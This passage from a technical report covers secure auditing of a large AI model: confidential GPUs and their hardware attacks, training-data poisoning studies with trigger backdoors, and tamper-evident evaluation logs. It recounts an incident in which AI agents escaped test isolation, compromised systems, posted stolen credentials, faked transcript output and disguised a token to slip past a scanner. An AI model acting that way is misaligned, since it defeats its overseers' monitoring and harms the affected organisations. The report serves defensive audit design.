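The large slowdown with standard software comes mainly from communication between the processor and the GPU. In confidential mode, each command to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and copies that normally happen in the background hold up the next step. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of generating text, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the commands once and sent them as a single unit, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, and the calculations hardly slowed down.

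Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. But they also published high figures, and other work agrees that the overhead depends on the task. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a high overhead on NVIDIA's H200 for short inputs and small batches, which shrinks as inputs and batches get larger. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput, and a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on. An audit made up of short multiple-choice answers is therefore likely to slow down more than one with long tasks, though even a 14% slowdown would add only a few hours to a day of testing.

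Size is a bigger problem for the 2 TB model. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a server with eight of them holds

$$8 \times 183 \text{ GB} = 1{,}464 \text{ GB}$$

The model needs at least 11 GPUs for the weights alone, so it has to run on two servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so traffic between the servers has to go through both processors instead. Asad and Grunseid expect this to cause difficulties but did not measure it. The percentages in the table can't be applied to a model this large.

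Splitting the model across two servers is the better choice, after a trial run with dummy weights of the same size. Storing each parameter in 1 byte would halve the model to 1 TB and fit it on one server, but the rounding would change the model slightly, so the auditor would be testing a different version from the one in the signed manifest.

Loading the weights onto the GPUs is less of a concern. The encrypted connection carries about 10 GB a second to each GPU, so if the weights are split among 16 GPUs, each 125 GB share would take at least 12.5 seconds to load. Reading and decrypting the files beforehand will probably take much longer.

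### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on TEEs, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use an *interposer*, a small device that the attacker plugs between the computer's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted data as it moves to and from memory. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

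Both exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. To save time, these processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. For example, a program might work through a secret key one bit at a time and write one of two values to the same address for each bit. An observer who sees the ciphertexts A, B, B, A can't decrypt either one, but knows that the bits are 0110 or 1001. With enough such observations, an attacker can reconstruct a key.

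Fixing this requires a change to the processor's encryption hardware. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but software updates can't add that to a server already in use. Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise these products will stop physical attacks, and NVIDIA likewise excludes physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or memory patterns). The companies describe their promises accurately, but customers are left with the risk. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the threat model for TEEs should include physical access.

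The cloud provider has physical access to a rented machine, yet the developer uses this protection partly to avoid trusting the provider. *AMD SEV-SNP* acknowledges the contradiction. Its design treats the company that runs the hypervisor as untrusted but assumes that the same company won't attack the running chip. A guarded data centre makes it harder to install an interposer, as *TEE Anchor* notes, so the protection still stops a remote intruder or an administrator working through software. It is much weaker against a technician with unsupervised access to the server.

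An attacker may be able to get the data key without entering the data centre. If they extract the signing key from a genuine chip of their own, they can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine, and a key service that accepts any genuine chip will send that machine the data key. The developer's key service should therefore accept only the chips that the provider has registered for this audit. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes one way to assure customers that a confidential machine runs in a data centre.

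*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, that uses only software and needs no interposer. AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a secret seed and their firmware version, which is meant to prevent an outdated chip from passing as an updated one. The attack extracts the seed, which lets the attacker derive the signing key for any firmware version, including the newest. Requiring updates therefore doesn't help, and the developer should leave Milan processors off the approved list.

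Other attacks work through software. *Proof of Cloud* cites three: TDXploit, which steps through a protected program one instruction at a time and watches the processor's cache; Heckler, which sends malicious interrupts; and Heracles, which feeds chosen data to AMD's memory encryption. NVIDIA disables fine-grained timers and profiling tools in its GPUs' confidential mode, which gives attackers less information. Hardware makers can patch some of these flaws, so the key service has to raise its minimum firmware version whenever they do.

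A weakness in the processor can also endanger the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, including the B200, rely on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code. They want AI chips that can block access on their own, even if the processor is compromised. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, works this way, but such features take chip makers years to develop, so the audit can't rely on them.

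The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. A developer that uses TDX or SEV-SNP must trust Intel or AMD to put no backdoor in the chip, guard its root keys and write sound firmware. Trask and colleagues argue that the provider would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to break the guarantee. That argument is reasonable for deliberate betrayal, but the Milan attack broke the guarantee without any collusion.

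According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) calls for a trusted execution environment that protects against physical attacks. The chips an auditor can rent don't meet that condition, which is another reason for the developer to keep the helpful-only version in-house.

### Trials with real organisations

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that used stand-ins for the confidential material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data that its owners don't want to share, ran the pilot on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The parties needed 28 minutes to agree on the computation and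 carry it out, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was machine time.

The pilot showed that the procedure works and that the human steps are the slowest. However, no secrets were at stake, and OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not meet the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual confidential material.

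Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI used unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context.

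According to the technical report *Double Blind Evals*, the model ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, so it was less than a twenty-fifth the size of the 2 TB model. The report gives neither the number of prompts nor the scores, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was. Running larger models across many protected machines is planned for future work.

Three of the conditions described above were not met. Some of the code that ran the model used proprietary Google components that the team judged too difficult to replace, so AVERI could not inspect everything, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the operating system in the TEE. Google's own service checked and signed the attestation.

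In the trial, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verification. The usual argument for a TEE, that the provider has no reason to conspire with the chip maker against its customer, is weaker here because the provider was also the company under test. The evaluators' questions were still better protected than in an ordinary remote test, where Google would have received them as readable text. The trial provides less evidence about protecting weights from a hostile host, because the model never left Google's cloud.

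The 2 TB audit would avoid that concentration because the developer, the auditor and the cloud provider are separate companies, and the developer's key service and the auditor can each verify the attestation independently. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that use the same software, PySyft, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

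## Moving training data

Model weights mostly move from the developer to whoever runs or tests the model, but training data moves in both directions. Developers bring in huge amounts of it from websites, data sellers and contractors, and an auditor may later ask to see what the model was trained on. When data leaves the developer, the main danger is a leak, as with weights. Incoming data can do harm even if it arrives complete and unaltered, because somebody may have planted malicious content in it before the transfer began.

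### A larger and messier load

Suppose the one-trillion-parameter model learned from 100 TB of text. At 10 gigabits per second, one copy takes

$$\frac{100 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \times 8 \text{ bits per byte}}{10^{10} \text{ bits per second}} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 22 hours, compared with 27 minutes for the weights. Each extra stop on the way can add another 22 hours. The collection also keeps changing as the developer adds sources, removes duplicates and adjusts its filters, so a copy is only useful if both sides know which version it is.

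The contents of training data make it harder to transfer than its size does. Chat records and scraped web pages contain names, addresses and medical details. Under EU data protection law, the developer needs a legal basis for sharing these with an auditor, and may need further safeguards if the auditor is outside the EU. A publisher's licence may let the developer train on a text but not share it with anyone else. Some material is dangerous or illegal to hold. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used for training. An auditor who stores a full copy of such a collection may be committing a crime, whatever the purpose.

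### Staging, screening and release

The draft SL5 standard treats poisoned training data as a form of malicious code. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same rules to everything a model might read, including test data, prompts, program code, configuration files, images and sound. External data go through five steps:

1. *Staging.* The data arrive in an area physically separate from the company's internal systems. The mechanism that moves data inwards enforces the screening, so an impatient employee can't skip it.
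2. *Automated screening.* Software looks for poisoned examples, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and inputs built to make a model fail. The company sets the thresholds according to risk, with stricter ones for training data and for code that runs its infrastructure.
3. *Quarantine.* Anything the software flags stays out. So does anything it can't process or finds ambiguous.
4. *Human review.* People examine the quarantined data, either all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the detector works.
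5. *Release.* Only data that have completed the screening move to internal systems.

The company also keeps samples of what it catches, and it records which version of the detector screened which data. When the detector improves, staff can rescan the older data.

At 100 TB, human review is the hardest step to carry out. At roughly 4 bytes per token, the collection has 25 trillion tokens, or 25 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of them (an invented figure), 2.5 million documents would go into quarantine. One reviewer reading a document a minute would need about 21 years of full-time work to check them all. This explains why the draft allows a sample, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the flagged documents that nobody reads. If they are web text, the developer can discard them, since losing 0.01% of the documents will hardly affect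 the model.

A larger gap concerns the data that the detector lets through. The draft's overview has all external data wait for both automated detection and human review, but its detailed controls require people to look only at what the detector has quarantined. Under the detailed version, no one has to review a poisoned document that the detector misses.

Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an unsolved research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require companies to invest in detection research, but leave open whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. The staging area still has some value without a good detector, because it catches crude attacks and gives the developer time to react to a warning about a source before the data reach a model.

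The screening software can itself be attacked. The draft warns of code written to deceive the language models that review it, and a document can similarly contain instructions aimed at a screening model. The screening model should therefore return only a score and be unable to release data or contact other systems.

An audit also brings in data, such as the examples the auditor uses to fine-tune its scratch copy of the model. These may look exactly like an attack because they are meant to remove the model's caution. The detector should flag them, and a reviewer can then release them only to the isolated scratch copy.

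### How few documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier study that used 0.1%. In a 100 TB collection, that would be 100 GB of planted text, which few attackers could get past a developer unnoticed.

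Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

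To measure success, they used *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was

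$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680 \text{ tokens}}{260 \times 10^{9} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

If the same number of poisoned documents worked on the model in the running example, the attacker would need about 1.7 MB of text in 100 TB, but nobody has shown that it would. The largest model in the experiment was about 77 times smaller, and the attack only made it useless on command, which is far easier than making it leak passwords. Random tokens are also easy for a filter to spot. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that a larger collection dilutes the poison.

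Smaller experiments had similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, so a developer can't count on later training to remove it.

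They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, so that it would answer harmful requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger the model still refused them, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

These results limit the value of a filter that catches only some poisoned documents. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the main experiment. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 625 documents and still get 250 through.

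Human reviewers can also miss poisoned data, even if they read every document carefully, because in some attacks each poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person who inspects it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls these attacks "clean label", and this property is one of the ways it classifies attacks.

#### The contractor's open folder

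Fine-tuning data need particular attention because developers often get them from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor's workforce, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of attacks through the public web.

An attacker may not need to join the workforce. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that a contractor had left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a publicly accessible folder. Hurel and colleagues write that the guidance covered which websites to mine, and that the report contained no evidence of misuse.

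The folder apparently held no weights and no training set, but a competitor could still learn from it which sources the company valued, and a poisoner could learn which pages to alter. Hurel and colleagues note more generally that knowledge of the training process makes targeted poisoning possible. Poisoning takes so few documents that a list of likely sources could save an attacker most of the work. Developers should therefore protect instructions for collecting data as strictly as the data itself, using named accounts that expire when the contract ends.

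### What a signature and a history can prove

Signatures and hashes can't reveal that training data was poisoned before it was signed. For example, an attacker might edit a web page before a data seller copies it and signs the collection. When the developer later checks the signature and hashes, everything matches. The same problem arises when an insider alters a model before the developer signs it.

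NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, concentrates on recording where data came from and what happened to them afterwards. It recommends a *provenance ledger*, a signed record of every change, in which users can add entries but not edit or delete them. The original data carry a signature, and whoever makes a later change signs the new version. If a developer permanently crops an image, the cropped version becomes a new entry that documents the change. The ledger is meant to stop any single party from altering the data without leaving a trace.

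The ledger is useful mainly after something goes wrong. Once the developer learns that one website was compromised between March and May, it can find every batch that includes pages from that site and every model trained on them. Without the ledger, it would have to search all 25 billion documents for poison it may not know how to recognise. The repair can still be expensive, because removing the documents from the collection does not change a model already trained on them.

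An append-only record conflicts with privacy law if it contains the data themselves, because people can have a right to make a company delete their information. The NSA guidance accepts that developers may have to delete older material that is no longer relevant. A developer can reconcile the two by keeping the documents in ordinary storage and only their hashes in the ledger. After a deletion, the entry shows that a document existed and when it went. (The hash of something short and guessable, like a phone number, can give the number away, so each hash should include a random value that the developer deletes with the document.)

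The guidance also urges buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a data set is free of *known* compromised data. This gives the seller a reason to check the data and the buyer someone to hold responsible. An honest seller can still sign one for a data set containing 250 poisoned documents that nobody has found.

### Four ways to let an auditor see the data

Hurel and colleagues put minimal documentation of the training data at access level AL1, *metadata* (descriptions of the data) and evaluation results at AL2, and the full data at AL3. As with weights, the access level doesn't specify where the auditor sees this material.

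The developer might claim that it filtered working attack code out of the 100 TB, which would support its position on cyberattacks. The auditor could check this claim in four ways.

| Access | What leaves the developer | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 100 TB | Anything about the contents, using its own tools and unobserved | Very little in the files themselves |
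| Random sample | 10,000 documents, about 40 MB | How common a kind of material is | Rare material |
| Query service | Approved counts and tables | Totals for the whole collection, and whether known texts appear in it | Whatever no approved query describes |
| Secure research room | Approved findings | Nearly everything a full copy allows | Anything the room's software can't analyse |

None of the four shows by itself that the model learned from these data. A developer could present a cleaned collection and train on another. The provenance ledger helps if the training software records the hash of each batch as it reads it, and if the auditor received a fingerprint of the ledger before the audit began. The auditor can then compare the batches it is shown with those in the training record. A developer could falsify that record too, but would have to start months before the audit.

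#### Samples

A random sample works well for measuring common material. If 2% of documents contain attack code, a sample of 10,000 will include about 200 of them, and the auditor's estimate will usually fall between 1.7% and 2.3%.

For rare material it is weak. Suppose the auditor finds no attack code in the sample. The highest share $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

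$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.03\%$$

In a collection of 25 billion documents, 0.03% is 7.5 million, so the filter could have missed several million pieces of attack code and the sample would still support the developer's claim. The sample is also almost useless for finding 250 poisoned documents, because the chance that it includes even one is about one in 10,000.

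The auditor has to choose the sample, because otherwise the developer could pick only harmless documents. The developer can first commit to the whole collection with a hash tree. The auditor then names 10,000 random positions, and the developer sends the documents at those positions with the hashes that prove they are part of the committed collection.

#### Queries

A query service searches the whole collection, so it can find rare material that a sample would miss, provided the auditor can describe it. For example, the auditor could submit a search for the code of a particular attack tool. The developer's system would run the search on all 100 TB and return only the number of matches. Unless the search runs in a trusted execution environment, the auditor has to trust that the system used the real data.

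Counts can also expose people. Suppose the service refuses any answer based on fewer than ten users. The auditor asks how many users from one company discussed depression with a chatbot, and the answer is 12. The auditor then repeats the question but excludes users with a certain job title, which only one person has, and the answer is 11. Both answers are allowed under the rule, but together they reveal that the person with that job title discussed depression with the chatbot.

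*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to every answer. When one person can change a count by at most one, the usual method adds a typical error of $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the typical error is 10, which hides the difference between 12 and 11 but hardly changes a count of 2 million. The $\varepsilon$ of each answer counts towards a fixed total, the privacy budget. A budget of 1 would allow ten such queries, which is very few for an audit.

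Hurel and colleagues recommend differential privacy and reviews of an auditor's query patterns to guard against capability reconstruction. The reviews suit this danger better. Differential privacy adds enough noise to hide one person's contribution, but a competitor wants to know what share of the data is program code or textbooks, and that amount of noise leaves such proportions intact.

The NSA guidance also suggests masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic invented ones. This works for an auditor studying the mix of subjects in the data, but not for one checking whether the developer removed personal data, because masking would replace any that was left.

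#### A research room with checked outputs

Statistical offices and health services have long faced the same problem, because researchers need detailed records that these bodies can't hand out. They use secure research environments, which are either physical rooms or locked-down remote desktops. The UK's Office for National Statistics organises its own around the "Five Safes": safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. An approved researcher analyses the records on the office's machines and can't copy anything out. The researcher submits each finished table or chart to trained staff, who check whether it discloses confidential information, then release it, ask for changes or refuse it.

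The checkers work from published rules. Under a rule of thumb in guidelines written for European statistical offices in 2010, every figure should rest on at least ten people or firms, and no single person or firm should account for more than half of a total. Checkers can make exceptions when a researcher shows that a particular result is safe. They also compare new tables with earlier ones, because subtracting one table from another can reveal confidential information even when each is safe on its own, as with the two counts above.

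For training data, the auditor's staff would work in such a room on the developer's premises. They could read documents, run their own detector for attack code over all 100 TB, and follow up anything odd the same afternoon. They would leave with a few pages of findings. A person could read everything that leaves the room, which would be impossible with 100 TB and unrealistic even with a 40 MB sample.

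The statistical rules need adapting because they are designed to protect the individuals and companies in the data. A table showing that 40% of the tokens are program code would pass easily, although the developer may regard that figure as a trade secret. The parties therefore need a second list of protected information that covers the developer's methods.

The rules for checking outputs also need to change, because the developer has a stake in the findings. A statistical office rarely minds whether a researcher finds that wages rose or fell, but a developer cares a great deal whether its filter failed. If the developer's own staff check the outputs, they can block an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk. The audit agreement should limit refusals to listed grounds, require written reasons, and send disputes to someone both sides chose in advance. It should also let the auditor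 publish how many findings the developer blocked.

The research room is the best of the four options for checking the claim about attack code. The auditor can run queries to find where suspicious material is concentrated, then read those documents in the room. A full copy would make the auditor less dependent on the developer's machines, but it would put 100 TB of other people's personal and licensed material on the auditor's disks. The room is still the best option despite the auditor's doubts about the machines that run the model, because the auditor's staff can bring in their own software and check the documents against hashes that the developer committed to earlier.

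## Moving test sets and evaluation logs

A cap on outgoing traffic does little to protect test sets and evaluation logs because these files are small. The developer and the auditor have to protect them in other ways, and partly from each other.

The auditor wants to keep its test questions out of the developer's training data, while the developer wants to keep the model's answers, the model's written reasoning and the details of its systems from rivals, some of which may be the auditor's other clients.

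### Protecting the questions

In an ordinary remote test, the developer's servers have to read the questions. Copies can stay in the request logs for weeks, and an employee who gathers training data from those logs might include the test questions without recognizing them. The audit agreement should name the systems that may store the questions, set a date for deleting them and forbid training on them. The auditor can't confirm from outside that the developer follows these terms.

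Running the test in a TEE or on the auditor's own machines can hide the questions from the developer. In the running example, the questions for the 2 TB copy never reach the developer. But the helpful-only version stays on the developer's servers, so the questions about cyberattacks have to go there.

The auditor can at least look for signs of a leak afterwards. One method is to put a *canary*, a unique random string, in every file of questions. If a later model can complete the string, the file was probably in its training data. This mostly catches accidents, since anyone who trained on the questions deliberately would delete the string first.

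Holding back some of the questions catches more. Suppose the auditor writes 800 questions, splits them at random and uses only 400. The developer's next model then gets 70% right on the used half and 60% on the unused half. The typical random error in that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 3.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the gap is about three times the error, and luck alone would produce one that large roughly once in 300 comparisons. The method misses a developer who trains on many similar questions, because the model would then improve on both halves. It also uses up the second half, so the auditor has to keep writing new questions.

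The developer may worry that the auditor might drop questions after seeing the answers. To guard against this, the auditor can send the developer a hash of the whole test set, with a random value mixed in, before the test. If the two sides later disagree, an arbitrator can check the questions against the hash without showing them to the developer.

### What a log contains

| Part of the log | Why the auditor needs it | What it can give away |
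|---|---|---|
| Prompts | To repeat the test | The auditor's questions |
| Answers | To check the scores | Dangerous instructions; examples for training a rival model |
| Written reasoning | To see whether the model suspected a test | How the developer trains its models to reason |
| Tool calls (commands the model ran, with their output) | To see what the model did | Passwords and the addresses of internal systems |
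| Scores and grading notes | To support the conclusions | How the auditor grades |
| Settings, such as the model version, system prompt and computing budget | To repeat the test under the same conditions | Unreleased versions and the developer's costs |

The records of the Hugging Face break-in contained several of these secrets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity tests in July, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the AI agents left each other messages on an improvised message board. One agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and immediately posted them there, so anyone who later received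 a copy of the board could have obtained credentials that still worked.

Other secrets are harder to recognise. One agent gave itself a name that apparently included the size of its computing budget. OpenAI treated that as intellectual property, and the published report replaces part of the name with "[big]". Software that searches logs for passwords would not have flagged the name.

### From recording to storage

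Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 tests on the 2 TB copy and each produces 50,000 tokens of log. At 4 bytes per token, the log comes to 2 GB, which fits within the 5 GB that the audit may send out. It goes through six steps:

1. *Record.* A logging service outside the test environment writes down each prompt, answer and tool call as it happens.
2. *Sign.* The service signs each entry and immediately sends the entry's hash to the developer.
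3. *Strip.* The auditor's staff make a copy without passwords, personal data or anything else the recipient may not see. The original stays sealed.
4. *Encrypt.* They encrypt the copy with a new key for that recipient.
5. *Send.* At 0.1 megabits per second, 2 GB takes about 44 hours, so the staff send a batch every day.
6. *Keep.* Each organisation stores its copy until an agreed date.

Where a log is recorded matters because a model can tamper with its own log. In the Hugging Face case, the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to fake them. Once an agent had broken out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine, it could start a background program that watched for a chosen word in its commands. When the word appeared, the program added invented text to the output, which the transcript recorded as real. METR estimates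 that over 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

Signing the log would not have helped, because the logging service would have signed the false output. A better defence is to record at two points. The server that runs the model logs what the model sent and received, and the host beneath the virtual machine logs which commands ran and what they returned. False output would then show up as a difference between the two logs, unless the agent had also broken into the host. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as "security-critical infrastructure".

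Stripping out secrets is unreliable too. One agent in the incident noticed that a scanner was rejecting files containing a database token, and decided to disguise the token so the scanner would miss it. The auditor should therefore assume that some secrets survive, and both sides should change every password the model could reach during the tests.

Stripping also causes a technical problem. Deleting a password changes the entry, so the entry no longer matches its signed hash. The logging service can avoid this by hashing each field separately and then hashing the results together:

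$$h_{\text{entry}} = H\big(H(\text{prompt}),\ H(\text{answer}),\ H(\text{tool output}),\ H(\text{settings})\big)$$

The auditor can withhold the settings by replacing them with their hash. The recipient can still compute $h_{\text{entry}}$ and confirm that the other fields are unchanged. As with the provenance ledger for training data, a random value in each field's hash prevents the recipient from guessing short secrets. The recipient can see which field was withheld, but has to trust the auditor about what it contained.

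For delivery and storage, Charnock and colleagues suggest encrypted file transfers and an audit trail of who connected, which files they opened and what they did. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes stricter measures at METR, an auditor. Researchers can see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access, most services accept logins only from approved devices, and METR's computers run only approved applications. Attackers do target auditors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that thieves had stolen a key for querying public models and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

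The storage period should last as long as somebody might challenge the findings, for instance a year after publication. After that, the hashes are worth keeping because they take up little space and reveal nothing, but the text of dangerous answers should be deleted because it remains a risk for as long as it exists.

### A log that nobody can quietly edit

The log should be *append-only*, like the provenance ledger for training data. A common way to make changes detectable is to include the previous entry's hash in each entry, so that every hash depends on the whole history up to that point.

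A toy version shows how this works. Three runs of a test measure how many of 100 hacking tasks the model completes. Each hash combines the previous hash with the new score $s_i$, modulo 97 as in the key-splitting example:

$$h_i = 5h_{i-1} + s_i \pmod{97}, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Somebody then changes the second score from 84 to 48 to make the model look safer.

| Run | Original score | Original hash | Score after the change | Recalculated hash |
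|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 84 | 6 | 48 | 67 |
| 3 | 71 | 4 | 71 | 18 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 18 at the end instead of 4. The toy hash is easy to cheat, because also changing the third score to 57 would bring the last hash back to 4. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a replacement entry that restores the last hash.

Even with a better hash function, whoever holds the log can change the second score, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain that ends in 18. Only someone who already knows that the chain should end in 4 will notice. Deleting the last entry is even easier, since the first two entries form a valid chain that ends in 6 and contain no sign that a third run took place.

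The remedy is to give an outside party a *commitment*, here the number of entries and the latest hash. If the developer has received "3 entries, hash 4", the auditor cannot alter the second score or drop the third run without contradicting that commitment. The auditor should send a new commitment after every entry, because the auditor can still change anything added since the last one. For 10,000 runs, the hashes total only 320 KB.

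A run that the auditor never recorded is harder to detect, because no later hash covers it. The auditor might run a test four times and log three. To prevent this, the auditor has to register a run number with the developer before each run, and the approved program on the test machines will not start without one. An unlogged run then shows up as a registered number with no result. This covers only machines that enforce the rule, so a developer could still rehearse a suspected test on another copy of its model without leaving a trace in the audit's log.

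### Who keeps the original

| Holder of the original log | What the holder could hide | What the holder could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Bad results; it also chooses what the auditor sees | The auditor's questions, perhaps into training data |
| Auditor | Mistakes in its own tests, or results that favour the developer | Answers, reasoning and details of the developer's systems |
| Both, with full copies | Little, because they can compare copies | Everything, from either of two places |
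| A neutral store | Little, if it is honest and competent | Everything, if it can read the files |

Giving both the developer and the auditor full copies of the log protects best against tampering, but it would reveal the auditor's test questions to the developer. In the running example, the auditor should keep a working copy, and the developer should receive the commitments and enough detail to fix any weaknesses found in testing. A neutral store holds the sealed original, encrypted so that the store can't read it. The parties can split the key among the developer, the auditor and an arbitrator, so that any two of them can open the log. If the auditor is accused of hiding a run and refuses to cooperate, the developer and the arbitrator can still open it.

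This is more elaborate than current practice. In the Hugging Face investigation, the developer held all the main records.

### The records behind the Hugging Face report

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a joint report on 26 August. Its three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI's staff had extracted for them. They could ask for more data, and several times they got it, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR left one detail unconfirmed because the team was off the premises when it added the passage, which suggests that the records stayed in the building.

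Their evidence improved with each visit:

- *29 to 31 July.* They worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.
- *5 and 6 August.* They asked how OpenAI had put the data together and ran further experiments.
- *15 and 16 August.* OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. A simple search for the message board's location had produced this set, which left less room for anyone's judgement about what was relevant.

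In total they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million message board entries. The entries came from a storage area with about 20 million files and folders. An OpenAI researcher helped them confirm that the other 18.8 million did not look like intentional messages. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators had two kinds of record, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' containers had restarted, so the team estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

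The check could not show whether anyone had altered the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but says agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it by 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important but cannot rule it out. Hourly commitments held outside those machines would have settled the question for everything up to the last untouched hour.

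The investigators relied on OpenAI's assurances for other points. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the storage software, which erased the messages on a previous board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI attested that it was not missing any critical steps. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redactions.

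The analysis depended on OpenAI too, because the team's AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied along with roughly $400,000 of free usage. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found no specific case of its analysis agents lying, but says it might have missed one.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the team paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. The team states on the first page that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

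This is decent evidence that the account of the attack is accurate, mainly because the team questioned its first set of data and got a better one. It is weaker evidence about anything OpenAI didn't think to extract. An investigation into a developer that wanted to hide something would need direct access to the logs.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and had still wanted it as recently as 5 October, according to two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential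 information without the company's consent.

To keep trade secrets from reaching rivals, the companies reportedly discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

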